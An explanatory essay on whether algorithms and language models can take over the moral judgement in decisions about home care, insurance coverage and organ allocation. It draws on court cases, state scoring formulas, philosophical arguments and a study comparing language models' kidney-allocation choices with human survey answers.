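# Algorithms and moral judgement in decisions about care and coverage

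## What moral judgement does in a care or coverage decision

Hospitals, insurers and governments use algorithms to help decide who gets treatment, who gets help at home and whose care an insurer will pay for. An algorithm is a fixed procedure, written by people or derived from data by a computer, that turns inputs into a score, a ranking or a decision. Any such decision about care or coverage involves finding out facts, predicting what will happen and making a moral judgement, which means deciding what ought to be done for someone or what someone is owed. Philosophers, doctors, lawyers and patients' advocates disagree about whether an algorithm can take over the moral judgement, and about what patients would lose if it did.

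An invented case helps to keep the parts separate. An 82-year-old woman with early dementia lives with her daughter. The mother needs someone nearby for several everyday tasks, forgets her tablets, and has twice this winter left a pan burning on the stove. The daughter does nearly all the caring and is worn out. She asks the public agency that runs home care for 20 hours of paid help a week. An assessor visits and fills in a questionnaire. The agency's formula puts the mother's needs at 20 hours and subtracts eight for help that a relative in the same house could give, so the agency offers 12.

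### Care, coverage and who pays

The agency has made a care decision and a coverage decision in one step. A care decision settles what treatment or support a person receives, and a coverage decision settles whether an insurer or public programme pays for it. In the United States the two often differ. A doctor may decide that a patient needs something that the insurer refuses to pay for, and the patient can then buy it only if she has the money.

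Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, covered nearly two-thirds of home care spending in the United States in 2023 (Mohamed, Burns and Watts, 2026, *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025*). Each state sets its own rules for who qualifies and how many hours of care they receive (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025, *Calculated Need*). For most state home care programmes, federal law requires that applicants need the level of care that a nursing home or similar institution would otherwise provide, but each state defines that level for itself.

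Much other American care requires prior authorization, which means the insurer will pay only if it approves the care beforehand. The National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2025) describes the usual steps. The doctor or other provider sends the insurer a request explaining the patient's need. The insurer then checks whether the service is medically necessary and right for the problem, whether something equally safe and effective would cost less, whether the patient has reached a limit, and whether the plan covers the service. Insurers typically say that a clinician does this review, but an algorithm or a person with less relevant experience can also do it. Pestaina and Pollitz point out in *Examining Prior Authorization in Health Insurance* that insurers often write the standards themselves.

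In 2025 the largest insurers refused between 12% and 18% of standard requests for prior authorisation, depending on the type of insurance, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Few patients appeal, but insurers reversed between 43% and 67% of the refusals that patients or their doctors did appeal. A reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document.

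"Medical necessity" is the standard by which an insurer judges whether care is needed and therefore covered. The wording varies by policy. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understanding Medical Necessity* describes it as care that a "prudent physician" would give, using professional standards and judgement, and that is not primarily for the convenience of the patient, the provider or the family. The eight more hours the daughter requested would let her sleep. The definition does not settle whether those hours are for the family's convenience or are what keeps the mother's care from collapsing, and more medical information about the mother would not settle it either.

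### Six parts of one decision

The agency's offer of 12 hours looks like a single act, but someone, or something, had to do six different jobs to produce it.

| Part | In the mother's case | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | What can she do alone, and what does her daughter do for her? | Mostly factual |
| Predicting outcomes | How likely is a fall, or a move to a nursing home, with 12 hours and with 20? | Factual, once someone has chosen the outcomes |
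| Setting value weights | How much does the daughter's exhaustion count against cost, or against hours for another family? | Moral |
| Applying the rule | How many hours do her answers yield? | Factual if the rule is exact, mixed if it contains words like "reasonable" |
| Considering an exception | Does something about this household call for a different result? | Mixed |
| Answering for the result | Who gives the daughter reasons, corrects a mistake and bears the consequences? | Moral: a duty that someone owes her |

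Even collecting the facts takes skill. The most widely used American home care questionnaire, the interRAI Home Care assessment, has more than 250 questions. For everyday activities, the assessor records the most help the person needed in the past three days. If the mother has had three good days, she will get a low score for need. A second assessor would very likely agree with the first, and both would have missed her real needs. Osman and colleagues use a similar example to show that agreement between assessors does not prove accuracy. They also note that people overestimate what they can do, or are too embarrassed to answer honestly.

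Computers have their clearest advantage in prediction, and economists have tried to define what prediction leaves undone. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) reserve the word "judgment" for decisions whose objective nobody can write down as code. Their later paper, *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), describes judgement as the effort of working out what each possible outcome would be worth. Suppose a very good forecast puts the mother's chance of entering a nursing home within the year at one in four on 12 hours and one in ten on 20. The agency still has to decide how bad that move would be and how much money it should spend to make it less likely.

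It is also hard to tell after the event whether the care that patients did not receive was necessary. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot in six states that requires prior authorization for selected services and encourages reviewers to use AI. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reported that steroid injections into the spine fell by 15% relative to the baseline over the first six months. Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers who measured the fall, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

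A value weight is how much one good counts against another in a rule. Weights can be hard to see in a working formula because they look like arithmetic. Osman and colleagues made them visible by running one real person's questionnaire answers through the formulas of five jurisdictions. The person lived in Missouri and had heart failure, a past stroke, incontinence and trouble with balance. Nebraska and Mississippi would have accepted this person, but New Jersey, Missouri and Washington, DC would not. The answers scored 87.5 points in Mississippi, where the threshold was 50, and 9 points in Missouri, where it was 18. Since the facts were identical, the whole difference came from the choice of questions, points and thresholds.

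New Jersey and Washington would also treat the invented mother differently if she had trouble with short-term memory and daily decisions and needed supervision with three everyday activities. New Jersey has an eligibility route for that combination. Washington's formula includes no questions from the questionnaire's section on cognition. It would give her three points for the three activities, but she needs nine.

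*Calculated Need* comes from Upturn, an advocacy group that wants universal home care, and concludes that no formula of this type can be a good one. The comparison does not support so broad a conclusion, because a state with less money might defend a higher threshold publicly and in good faith. But the comparison does show that the thresholds are decisions about who should get help, and that a more accurate questionnaire would not remove the need to make them.

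The eight hours the agency subtracted for the daughter also have a real counterpart. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), a severely disabled man of 26 challenged the yearly sum his council offered for his care. The council's points system gave him the maximum of £61,000, and a second calculator for severe cases raised this to about £85,000. A social worker had put the cost at about £157,000. If the council had counted a reasonable amount of help from his family, the figure would have been about £46,000. The judges explained that, under the law of the time, a council had to ask what the person's needs were, whether it was necessary for the council to meet them, what services that required and what those would reasonably cost. In answering the second question, it could consider whether relatives could "reasonably" meet the need. An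 agency cannot work out what is reasonable to ask of the daughter just by counting her free evenings.

The court accepted the points system as a lawful way to reach a first estimate, which staff then had to check against the cost of the actual services. That check allows for exceptions, so it requires discretion, the authority to decide within limits where the rule does not settle the matter. Sometimes it also requires an override, in which a person replaces the algorithm's output with a different decision. A formula can also include some room for discretion. Mississippi, for example, gives a second review to anyone who scores between 45 and 49, just below its threshold, but that provision does not cover someone with 30 points and a very unusual household.

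The judges found that the council should have explained its figure earlier and in more detail. The man still lost his case, because the reasons had come out during the litigation and any error had probably favoured him.

### Rules, trained models and language models

The formulas above are written scoring rules. People chose every question and point value, so a reader who obtains the document can find the rule that deducts eight hours for the daughter's help and argue with it.

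Designers train a model by giving a computer many past cases and a target to predict, and the computer finds the weights that best fit those cases. If the target is the number of hours that assessors awarded in the past, the model will learn the assessors' patterns, including any habit of giving less to women with daughters at home. Nobody wrote that weight down, and perhaps nobody intended it. The choice of target can do harm even when the model predicts it well. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) describes a commercial algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable conditions, the algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were less sick.

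A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and gives reasons in ordinary language. The agency could give it the daughter's letter and ask for a recommendation. The model can take in details that no questionnaire covers, such as the burnt pan, which makes it look more like a human judge than a table of points does. But there is no table to inspect, and the reasons the model gives may not accurately describe how it reached its recommendation.

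### What "replace" can mean

The claim that an algorithm replaces human judgement may mean that it reaches the same verdicts as people do. An agency can test this by running the algorithm on a thousand old files with the awards hidden and counting how often it comes close to what experienced assessors gave.

It may instead mean that the algorithm holds the authority to decide. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* describes how Arkansas made this change in two steps. Until 2013 a nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and set the hours of home care. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions and still set the hours. From 2016 the nurse asked the same questions but no longer set the hours. Instead, an algorithm sorted the person into one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours. A lawyer for Legal Aid, which was suing the state, said most recipients dropped from about eight hours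 a day to about five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

A person can also hold authority only on paper. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that private companies in Medicare's pilot use AI tools to review the requests, and that a clinician must review every denial. The clinician's actual authority depends on their time, information and willingness to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can remove that authority even when the rules stay the same.

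The third meaning is accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Suppose the agency's algorithm passes the test on old files almost perfectly, and a panel of experienced assessors would also have given the mother 12 hours. The algorithm has then succeeded at reaching verdicts. But one evening the mother falls while her daughter is asleep, and the daughter wants to know why the agency counted her evenings as available. A language model could write her a fluent reply, but the algorithm holds no post or licence, it has no money to compensate her, and a court cannot order it to reconsider.

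The agency can do these things, and if it does, the algorithm has not replaced it in this sense. It is worse if nobody answers. Several states refused Osman and colleagues access to their formulas, sometimes saying these were trade secrets. A daughter who cannot see the formula has little chance of showing where it went wrong.

### Two arguments about the moral part

Some critics argue that moral judgement needs capacities that no computation has. Sparks defends the first part of this argument, that judgement needs a special capacity, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*. A risk score may matter morally, but producing one is not the same as judging, because someone who judges can step back from any aim or rule and ask whether it would be right to follow it. A model that predicts assessors' awards cannot consider whether assessors were wrong all along to treat daughters as free labour. Sparks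 calls this aping the judgements of imperfect humans at one time and place. He does not rule out a machine capable of moral judgement, but thinks nobody yet knows how to build one. Other critics say that moral judgement needs empathy or a grasp of context. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) collected such reasons and opposing ones from 44 publications, but only one of the 44 rested on empirical research, so the collection is a survey of opinion. The claim that no machine of any design could judge morally needs an argument about computation itself, which the case of a son deciding about his father's life support will provide.

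The other argument is that human judgement is too biased and inconsistent to be the standard. One nurse might give a mother 12 hours of care and another 20, depending on how well her daughter pleads. When Legal Aid proposed that Arkansas go back to letting nurses set the hours, the state's Medicaid director was told by email that the federal agency in charge "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Some of the papers that Benzinger and colleagues reviewed argue that surrogates, the relatives or others who decide for a patient unable to decide, often fail to choose what the patient would have wanted. Committees can be biased or inconsistent too, as the one that chose dialysis patients in Seattle will show. Critics can reply that a formula can be consistently wrong, and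 that a model trained on biased decisions will repeat them. Defenders can answer that a model need not learn from those decisions. KFF gives the example of researchers who trained a model on knee x-rays to predict the pain that patients themselves reported, because the standard grading understated the pain of Black and lower-income patients. The model captured far more of the racial difference in pain than the grading did, although the researchers first had to decide that it should predict patients' own reports.

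## A son deciding about his father's life support

Some critics think a machine could give excellent answers to moral questions without making a moral judgement. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues for this view with an invented case. Zack, a utilitarian moral philosopher, has argued for most of his working life that the right act is the one that benefits the most people, but in his own life he has often put the people close to him first. A car accident leaves him in a coma. He left no instructions, so his only child, Adam, has to decide as his surrogate. If Adam asks the doctors to stop life support, Zack will most likely die, and surgeons could use his organs to save three people. If the doctors do all they can, Zack will most likely live another ten years with a lower quality of life. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do.

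A friend tells Adam about a phone app. Its developers trained it on a vast database of ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, and it can very accurately reproduce the advice a panel of ethics experts would give about any situation. Adam enters the details, does what the app recommends and sleeps well that night. Sparrow does not say what the app recommended, and his objection would be the same either way.

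### The mortgage and the car

Sparrow compares Adam's case with two ordinary ones. Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant friend recommended. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes won't start. He takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and follows the engineer's advice without further thought.

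Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, and it would be odd to call either of them shallow. If the engineer is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he made a reasonable choice with the information he had. Sparrow expects most readers to judge Adam differently, as someone who has hardly thought about whether his father should live. If Adam later comes to believe that his choice was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he did, and he will not be able to console himself as Charles can, even though the app has a good record.

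The case has a weakness as evidence about machines, though, because Adam would look just as shallow if he telephoned the actual panel of experts, wrote down their verdict and acted on it without asking any questions. Readers may therefore be reacting not to the app but to deference, which means acting on someone else's moral conclusion without working through the reasons. Sparrow accepts part of this, since he holds that nobody can escape responsibility for a moral decision by following advice from any source. He needs a further argument to show that a machine is a worse adviser than a person, and he takes it from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita.

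### What Sparrow takes from Gaita

Gaita calls his theme "the personal in ethics". Adam's character and history enter into what he is deciding and how well he decides it, whereas anyone with the right training could do Brian's sum and the answer would be just as correct. Gaita does not mean that moral questions are matters of taste, and Adam cannot make his choice right just by approving of it. If an accountant gets a sum wrong because he is tired, a colleague can describe the mistake without mentioning the tiredness. But if Adam keeps his father alive out of sentimentality, Gaita counts the sentimentality as part of what is wrong with the decision, and not merely as the cause of the error.

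Gaita similarly argues that some people have something to say about a moral question, while others can use the same words and have nothing to say. A woman who once agreed to end her own father's treatment might tell Adam that he will go back over this night for years. He would have a reason to listen to her that he would not have if he read the same sentence on a card. Sparrow's own example is a profound remark that becomes banal when printed on a tea towel.

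The argument that Sparrow builds from this has roughly six steps:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Other people can do Brian's calculation for him, but nobody can take Adam's decision in such a way that it stops being Adam's.
2. Moral advice gets much of its force from the adviser's life. Listeners tell a wise adviser from a glib one by how that person has lived, and by face, voice and manner.
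3. A machine has no life, face or body of this kind. Nobody can tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies, and its advice has the same standing as a book's.
4. To make a moral decision of its own, a machine would have to be capable of remorse. It would need a life that guilt could ruin and forgiveness could change.
5. People could not have good grounds for believing that a machine felt remorse, because no amount of output would remove the doubt about what lay behind it.
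6. A machine therefore cannot relieve Adam of his decision, advise him as a wise person could, or make a moral decision itself.

Sparrow acknowledges that he took seminars with Gaita and is unsure how much he has added beyond applying Gaita's ideas to AI. His conclusion still allows machines to help Adam a good deal. They can help with factual questions, such as how well his father is likely to live or how many patients the organs would save. They can also explain expected utility or virtue ethics, which can help him see the problem differently. Sparrow thinks the value of such an explanation does not depend on who provides it.

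The fifth step is the hardest to assess. Sparrow says that people ordinarily see emotions in one another's faces rather than infer them from evidence. He allows that people might see emotions the same way in something that lived alongside them and had the right expressive body, but he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine. That suspicion comes close to making his conclusion true by definition. His argument does fit the software that hospitals and insurers use, which has no expressive body and does not live alongside people.

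### Gogoshin's version, and what is wrong with deference

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies by rewriting the story to give Adam an AI system called Hal, which has recorded and analysed so much of his behaviour that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed, undecided and running out of time. He thinks of tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He realises that he knew his father best, then asks who knows him best and settles on Hal. He accepts its help, knowing that no answer is perfect and that he alone will have to live with the result.

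Gogoshin thinks that readers will not criticise this Adam, and that seems right. But the story differs from Sparrow's in more than the quality of the software. Adam now struggles with the decision and accepts that it is his. Hal, for its part, forecasts which choice would best fit Adam's values and what it knows of Zack's, and Gogoshin concedes that it need have no values of its own. It could work perfectly and still repeat Adam's blind spots. (Whether software could predict what Zack himself would want is a separate matter, which a later case takes up.)

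Gogoshin also doubts that moral agency requires remorse or that advice must be backed by the adviser's own life. People often know what is right but fail to do it because they are weak-willed, selfish or inattentive, and a machine might be better than a person at following its own advice. Remorse punishes people and helps them reform, but Gogoshin suggests that a machine might notice what matters morally and act on it without remorse. Gogoshin does not describe a machine that does this. The reply about tea towels is more persuasive. Someone might read a moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, and still conclude that it was true and worth acting on.

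If that is right, Adam's mistake was to accept a conclusion without the understanding that should go with it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what people can do when they understand why something is so. They can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Sparrow's Adam can do none of this with the app's recommendation. If the doctors report the next morning that Zack's outlook has improved, Adam cannot tell whether the recommendation still holds without asking the app again. Charles doesn't understand his engine either, but he only wanted a car that starts, whereas Adam may one day have to explain his decision to Zack.

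Unlike Sparrow's app, a language model can give reasons that Adam could examine and reject, though he may not examine them. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues on clinicians whose first assessment an AI system had confirmed. The clinicians tended to accept the agreement uncritically, which led to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions. Showing them the system's reasoning did not meaningfully help. An adviser like Hal, which is good at predicting what Adam already leans towards, could well make this problem worse.

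### Whether a moral judge must be able to feel

Carissa Véliz gives a different reason for excluding machines, which does not depend on anyone's biography. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks readers to imagine creatures that behave exactly as people do, donating to charity or betraying their friends, but feel nothing. She argues that such a creature could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but could not be a moral agent. Her argument has four premises:

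1. A moral agent is someone who can be responsible for what she does and answer to others for it.
2. Responsibility of this kind requires responding to moral reasons as reasons, and not just behaving as they would require.
3. Responding to them as reasons requires some experience of pleasure and pain, which Véliz calls sentience.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving, since it has never felt pain. She thinks people can sympathise with experiences they have not had, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. But she thinks a being that has felt nothing at all cannot value anything, and that its "values" would be items on a list with numbers beside them.

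Véliz uses psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Some have high IQs and can discuss moral arguments, but they feel no guilt or sympathy, and she follows philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents. Semler answers that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents, or may fall short of full moral agency because of other defects in how they govern themselves. The example also cannot isolate the role of sentience, because psychopaths can feel pain. Véliz suggests that they may feel it less, and adds that in any case she considers sentience necessary but not sufficient for moral agency.

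Semler's main reply is that a machine without conscious experience could in principle have every ability that moral agency requires. It could act on beliefs and desires, if those are states defined by their function and not by how they feel. It could use moral concepts correctly, recognise that someone's pain counts against an action, and change its decision accordingly. People already understand many wrongs without having had the experiences involved. Someone who has only known ordinary sadness does not grasp depression by imagining a stronger version of it, and nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

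All of these examples involve people who have felt something. Véliz can say that a little experience of pain lets them understand the rest. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, but argues that defenders of the requirement still have to explain what that little experience contributes. The argument therefore weakens Véliz's third premise without refuting it, and Semler does not claim that present AI systems are moral agents.

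Language models make the disagreement more pressing, since they produce the explanations and comparisons on Hills's list. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who work in bioethics in Lithuania, reply that these models only mimic rational thinking, and that more data or a better design would not change this. They argue that moral agency requires consciousness and a practical sensitivity that nobody can write down. Semler disputes that consciousness is required. The point about practical sensitivity is related to the claim that morality cannot be written as rules, which the Australian home-care case will test. Studies that compare a model's verdicts with people's, as the kidney studies in the next case do, cannot settle the matter, because Véliz's zombies would give the same verdicts as people.

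### A right act without the right reasons

Writing in 2015 about weapons that choose their own targets, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser focus on the reasons behind a decision. A soldier might enlist because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but only ever fire at lawful targets. Most people would object to sending him, even though his conduct looks correct from the outside. They would also be uneasy about a sociopath who obeyed every rule of war but was unmoved by the moral reasons for them.

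The argument has three premises. Acting rightly includes acting for the right reasons. Acting for a reason means either having a belief and a desire that lead to the action, or taking some fact to count in its favour. A machine does neither. So a machine never acts for the right reasons, even when it does what a good person would have done. The three philosophers consider this a serious but not decisive objection to letting machines make life-and-death decisions. They accept that a machine that made far fewer mistakes than people might be the better choice overall.

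Semler would reject the third premise, because a machine without feelings might still want to do what is right and believe that helping a stranger is right. An objection to the first premise matters more for patients. It holds that whoever makes the decision owes the patient a good decision, whatever they feel. Suppose Adam ends the treatment because he wants to inherit the house, and Zack would also have chosen to end it. Adam has behaved badly, but it is less clear that Zack has lost anything he had a claim to.

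Zack's friends would still not want Adam to decide, partly because a greedy son would probably have made the same choice if Zack had wanted to live. A hospital could test an algorithm for this kind of unreliability by changing the facts and seeing whether the output changed as it should. Another reason is harder to test. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a patient whose clinician hands this responsibility to an algorithm has no one he can trust with his vulnerability. He would lose this even if every decision were correct, although the loss matters more to a patient who is awake than to Zack in his coma.

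Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, go further and argue that some machines should make moral judgements. They set aside the question of consciousness and defend an "explicit ethical agent", a machine that represents moral considerations, weighs them and acts on the result. (Véliz denies that such an agent could exist without sentience.) A robot nurse sorting patients in an emergency may not have enough medicine for everyone, and making it safer will not settle whom it should treat. A robot built only for safety would also make sure a patient always took her tablets, even when she had decided to refuse them.

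Formosa and Ryan argue for such machines only where someone must weigh one person's safety against another's, or against a value such as the patient's freedom to refuse, and where passing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. They also take seriously the worry that people who hand over moral work will lose the skill of doing it. Adam is present and has time to think, so their argument doesn't support giving his decision to a machine. But "too inefficient" is a much looser condition than "impossible", and an insurer with thousands of requests a day could easily claim to meet it.

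### Whether the limits of computation rule machines out

Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that a machine that has learned its moral principles from data is not a moral agent. The argument uses the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. No single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Passamonti argues that a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in all circumstances and in time, and that nobody can guarantee this in advance for such a machine.

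His example is a military drone on its way to bomb an airbase when civilians gather nearby. If its program never finishes calculating, the drone will strike without the program having reached a decision. The hospital equivalent would be a ventilator that keeps running because a program never finishes working out whether to recommend stopping it.

The theorem does not support such a strong conclusion. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can often prove that a particular program will stop. They can also set a time limit, after which the program must hand the case to a doctor. The theorem also applies to programs that people write by hand, although Passamonti confines his conclusion to machines that learn and leaves other machines for further study.

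Passamonti also says, without giving an argument, that a human operator in the same position would always decide. But people sometimes freeze, and Adam cannot make up his mind in either version of the story. The ventilator keeps running while he hesitates. If an agent must be guaranteed in advance to reach every decision in time, neither Adam nor any hospital ethics committee meets the requirement. Passamonti could reply that human thought is not computation, but he would need a separate argument for that, and it still would not show that people always decide. His example does support a practical precaution, which is that a hospital should settle beforehand what happens to the patient if the person or system responsible reaches no decision.

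### From the bedside to the claims office

Suppose the doctors save Zack and he needs two months in a rehabilitation hospital. His insurer requires prior authorization. The reviewer works in another city and has never met him. She has his file, the insurer's criteria and a long queue of other requests.

Part of what made Adam's decision personal does not apply to the reviewer. Something would be lost if Adam fell ill and a stranger had to decide in his place, but a colleague can take over the reviewer's file, and Zack would have a fair complaint if the answer depended on which of them opened it. He wants the right decision and an explanation from her, not wisdom, so it matters little whether her life gives her words moral authority. In these respects she is closer to Charles's mechanic than to Adam, but her question can still be a moral one, such as whether "medically necessary" covers care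 whose main benefit is that Zack can live at home.

Sparrow's view of responsibility still applies here. It extends beyond families at bedsides, since he also mentions algorithms that decide whether to foreclose on a mortgage. When an organisation uses a machine, he argues, the machine's designers or users face the moral dilemma and are responsible for the result. For Zack's claim, these are the people who wrote the criteria and chose the software, as well as any reviewer who signs the refusal. Whether such arrangements leave gaps in responsibility is discussed later, under accountability.

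Omeljančiuk and colleagues base moral agency in medicine on the face-to-face meeting of clinician and patient. Following the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, they distinguish what can be wrong, what can be done and what should be done for this patient, and they reserve the last question for the clinician's practical wisdom. But the human reviewer has not met Zack either, so if the argument is sound, it counts as much against her overruling his doctor as against an algorithm doing so.

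The reviewer, presumably unlike the algorithm, can feel. But Semler points out that people who object to robot judges must explain why a particular decision needs a conscious decider, and people who object to algorithms deciding claims must do the same. Adam's decision plausibly does need one, because his love for his father is part of what he has to weigh. The reviewer may feel very little as she reads a file of codes and test results, and her refusal letter would look the same whatever she felt.

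A better answer comes from Véliz's remark that an algorithm cannot object to its own purpose. Her example is software that finds customers for poor-quality for-profit colleges by searching the poorest areas for people who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The software cannot wonder whether this is wrong, or resign. A reviewer who sees that the criteria will send Zack to a nursing home he does not need can approve the request anyway, complain to a regulator or leave the job. She is much less likely to do any of these things if her employer gives her two minutes for each file and penalises her for approving too many requests.

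## Machines asked who should get a kidney

A transplant surgeon who has one kidney and two suitable patients must turn one of them away. This is a moral choice even though she has no personal tie to either patient. Researchers have asked people and language models to make similar choices. The models' answers show what advice a hospital would get if it consulted one, but they cannot settle whether a machine can make a moral judgement of its own.

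### What the models answered

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 language models short invented cases about two people who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. Whoever does not get the kidney will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year.

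The models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, date from April 2026. Seven models could run with or without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, making 19 configurations in total. The study ran each configuration in ten separate sessions for every version of the case and treated each session as the equivalent of one human participant. The human answers came from two earlier online surveys, with 188 and 445 usable participants.

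In the first set of cases, someone has already given the kidney to Patient A because of Patient B's behaviour, and the model rates how responsible Patient B is. In the second set, the model chooses who gets the kidney. Patient B has stopped that behaviour in these cases, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
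| Is B responsible for the disease? (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is B responsible for not getting the kidney? (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Would it be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour? (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Is it B's own fault if A gets the kidney for this reason? (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% with extended reasoning, 24.7% without |

In the survey, 3.2% of people gave the kidney to Patient B, about 29% left it to chance, and the rest chose the other patient. The models left it to chance in 82.6% of trials. If surgeons chose as the people surveyed did, Patient B would get the kidney about 18% of the time, including half of the random draws. If surgeons followed a model that always chose at random, Patient B would get it 50% of the time.

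Hosseini and colleagues call this pattern a judgment-consequence gap because the models judge Patient B responsible, but that judgment doesn't affect who they choose to get the kidney. Two models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human answers, but it picked Patient B in roughly a fifth of trials.

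Extended reasoning raised the models' ratings of Patient B's responsibility by 0.36 of a point for the disease and 0.56 for losing the kidney, which brought them closer to people's ratings. The models' choices did not move closer to people's. The seven models chose at random in 88.0% of trials with extended reasoning and 81.5% without it. Most of that difference came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from choosing Patient A in 32.8% of trials to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini went from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five hardly ever chose Patient A in either mode, so the evidence that reasoning widens the gap between the models' choices and people's is weak.

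The second set of cases also varied what Patient B could have known. The models chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when Patient B knew the risk, and in 7.5% when Patient B did not know and had no easy way to find out. (For the models without extended reasoning, the paper gives two different sets of figures, a fall from 37.4% to 12.6% and a fall from 30.6% to 10.3%, both of about two-thirds.) The rate for people also fell, but much less, from about 71% to 62%. When Patient B had been wrongly told that the habit was safe, the models responded much as they did when Patient B could not have known, and it made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system.

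### How far the human comparison goes

The people in the surveys were not transplant doctors or patients on a waiting list. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their human samples mainly reflect Western, educated populations, and that people elsewhere may think differently about blame. They also tested the models on cases about lung cancer treatment and hip replacement. Most models again chose at random, but the researchers had no comparable human answers.

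The format also differed. Each person in the second survey saw only one level of knowledge, whereas each model saw all of them in a single conversation, which could have made the differences in knowledge stand out to the models. When the researchers asked every question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. The format therefore explains some of the gap between the models and people, but 64% is still more than twice the human rate.

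The models agreed closely with people about responsibility in the first set of cases, but the kidney choices come from the second. In that second set, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the disease at 3.89 out of 7, well below the human rating of 5.17. Much of that difference came from the patients who could not have known the risk. Where Patient B did know, the models' rating rose to 5.07, and the name "judgment-consequence gap" fits those cases best.

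### Wrong, fairer or trained that way

The models may be wrong. Someone has to go without the kidney, and a defender of the majority can say that a person who knowingly ran a risk should bear the consequences before a person who did not. Choosing Patient A would not punish Patient B, who would get the kidney if nobody else needed it.

Or the models may be fairer than the public. *Responsibility amid the Social Determinants of Health* describes Joe, who took up smoking partly because he was among smokers and would never have started if he had spent his summers in an office. Some bioethicists conclude that people like Joe are not responsible for their health, so responsibility should not decide who gets care. But the models held Patient B responsible, so their answers fit better with the view that people can be responsible for an illness and still have an equal claim to treatment. Someone who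 cares only about future benefit would also have no reason to prefer Patient A, because the two patients' prospects are equal in this case.

The models' position is not unusual in medicine. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that most kidney exchanges decide by medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. Members of the public also want to consider whether a patient's misbehaviour caused the disease.

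The third possibility is that the models repeat what their developers trained into them. Developers commonly adjust a model by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and this can penalise answers that look discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the models also rated a choice based on behaviour as unfair, which goes beyond avoiding the choice. Five of them still mostly chose chance when the researchers reworded the option as "flip a coin" (73.5% of trials) or "leave it to chance" (77.8%), but chose it less often when it read "decline to choose" (59.1%). Models also choose between patients in some cases. In an earlier study by Dickerson and colleagues (2025), models rarely chose to flip a coin when the patients differed in things like age, dependants and general health.

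The researchers also examined the written reasoning of five configurations across 450 trials. In 279 trials, the model rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of those, it acknowledged the responsibility before appealing to fairness. However, the researchers sorted the reasons with a fairly crude keyword search, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

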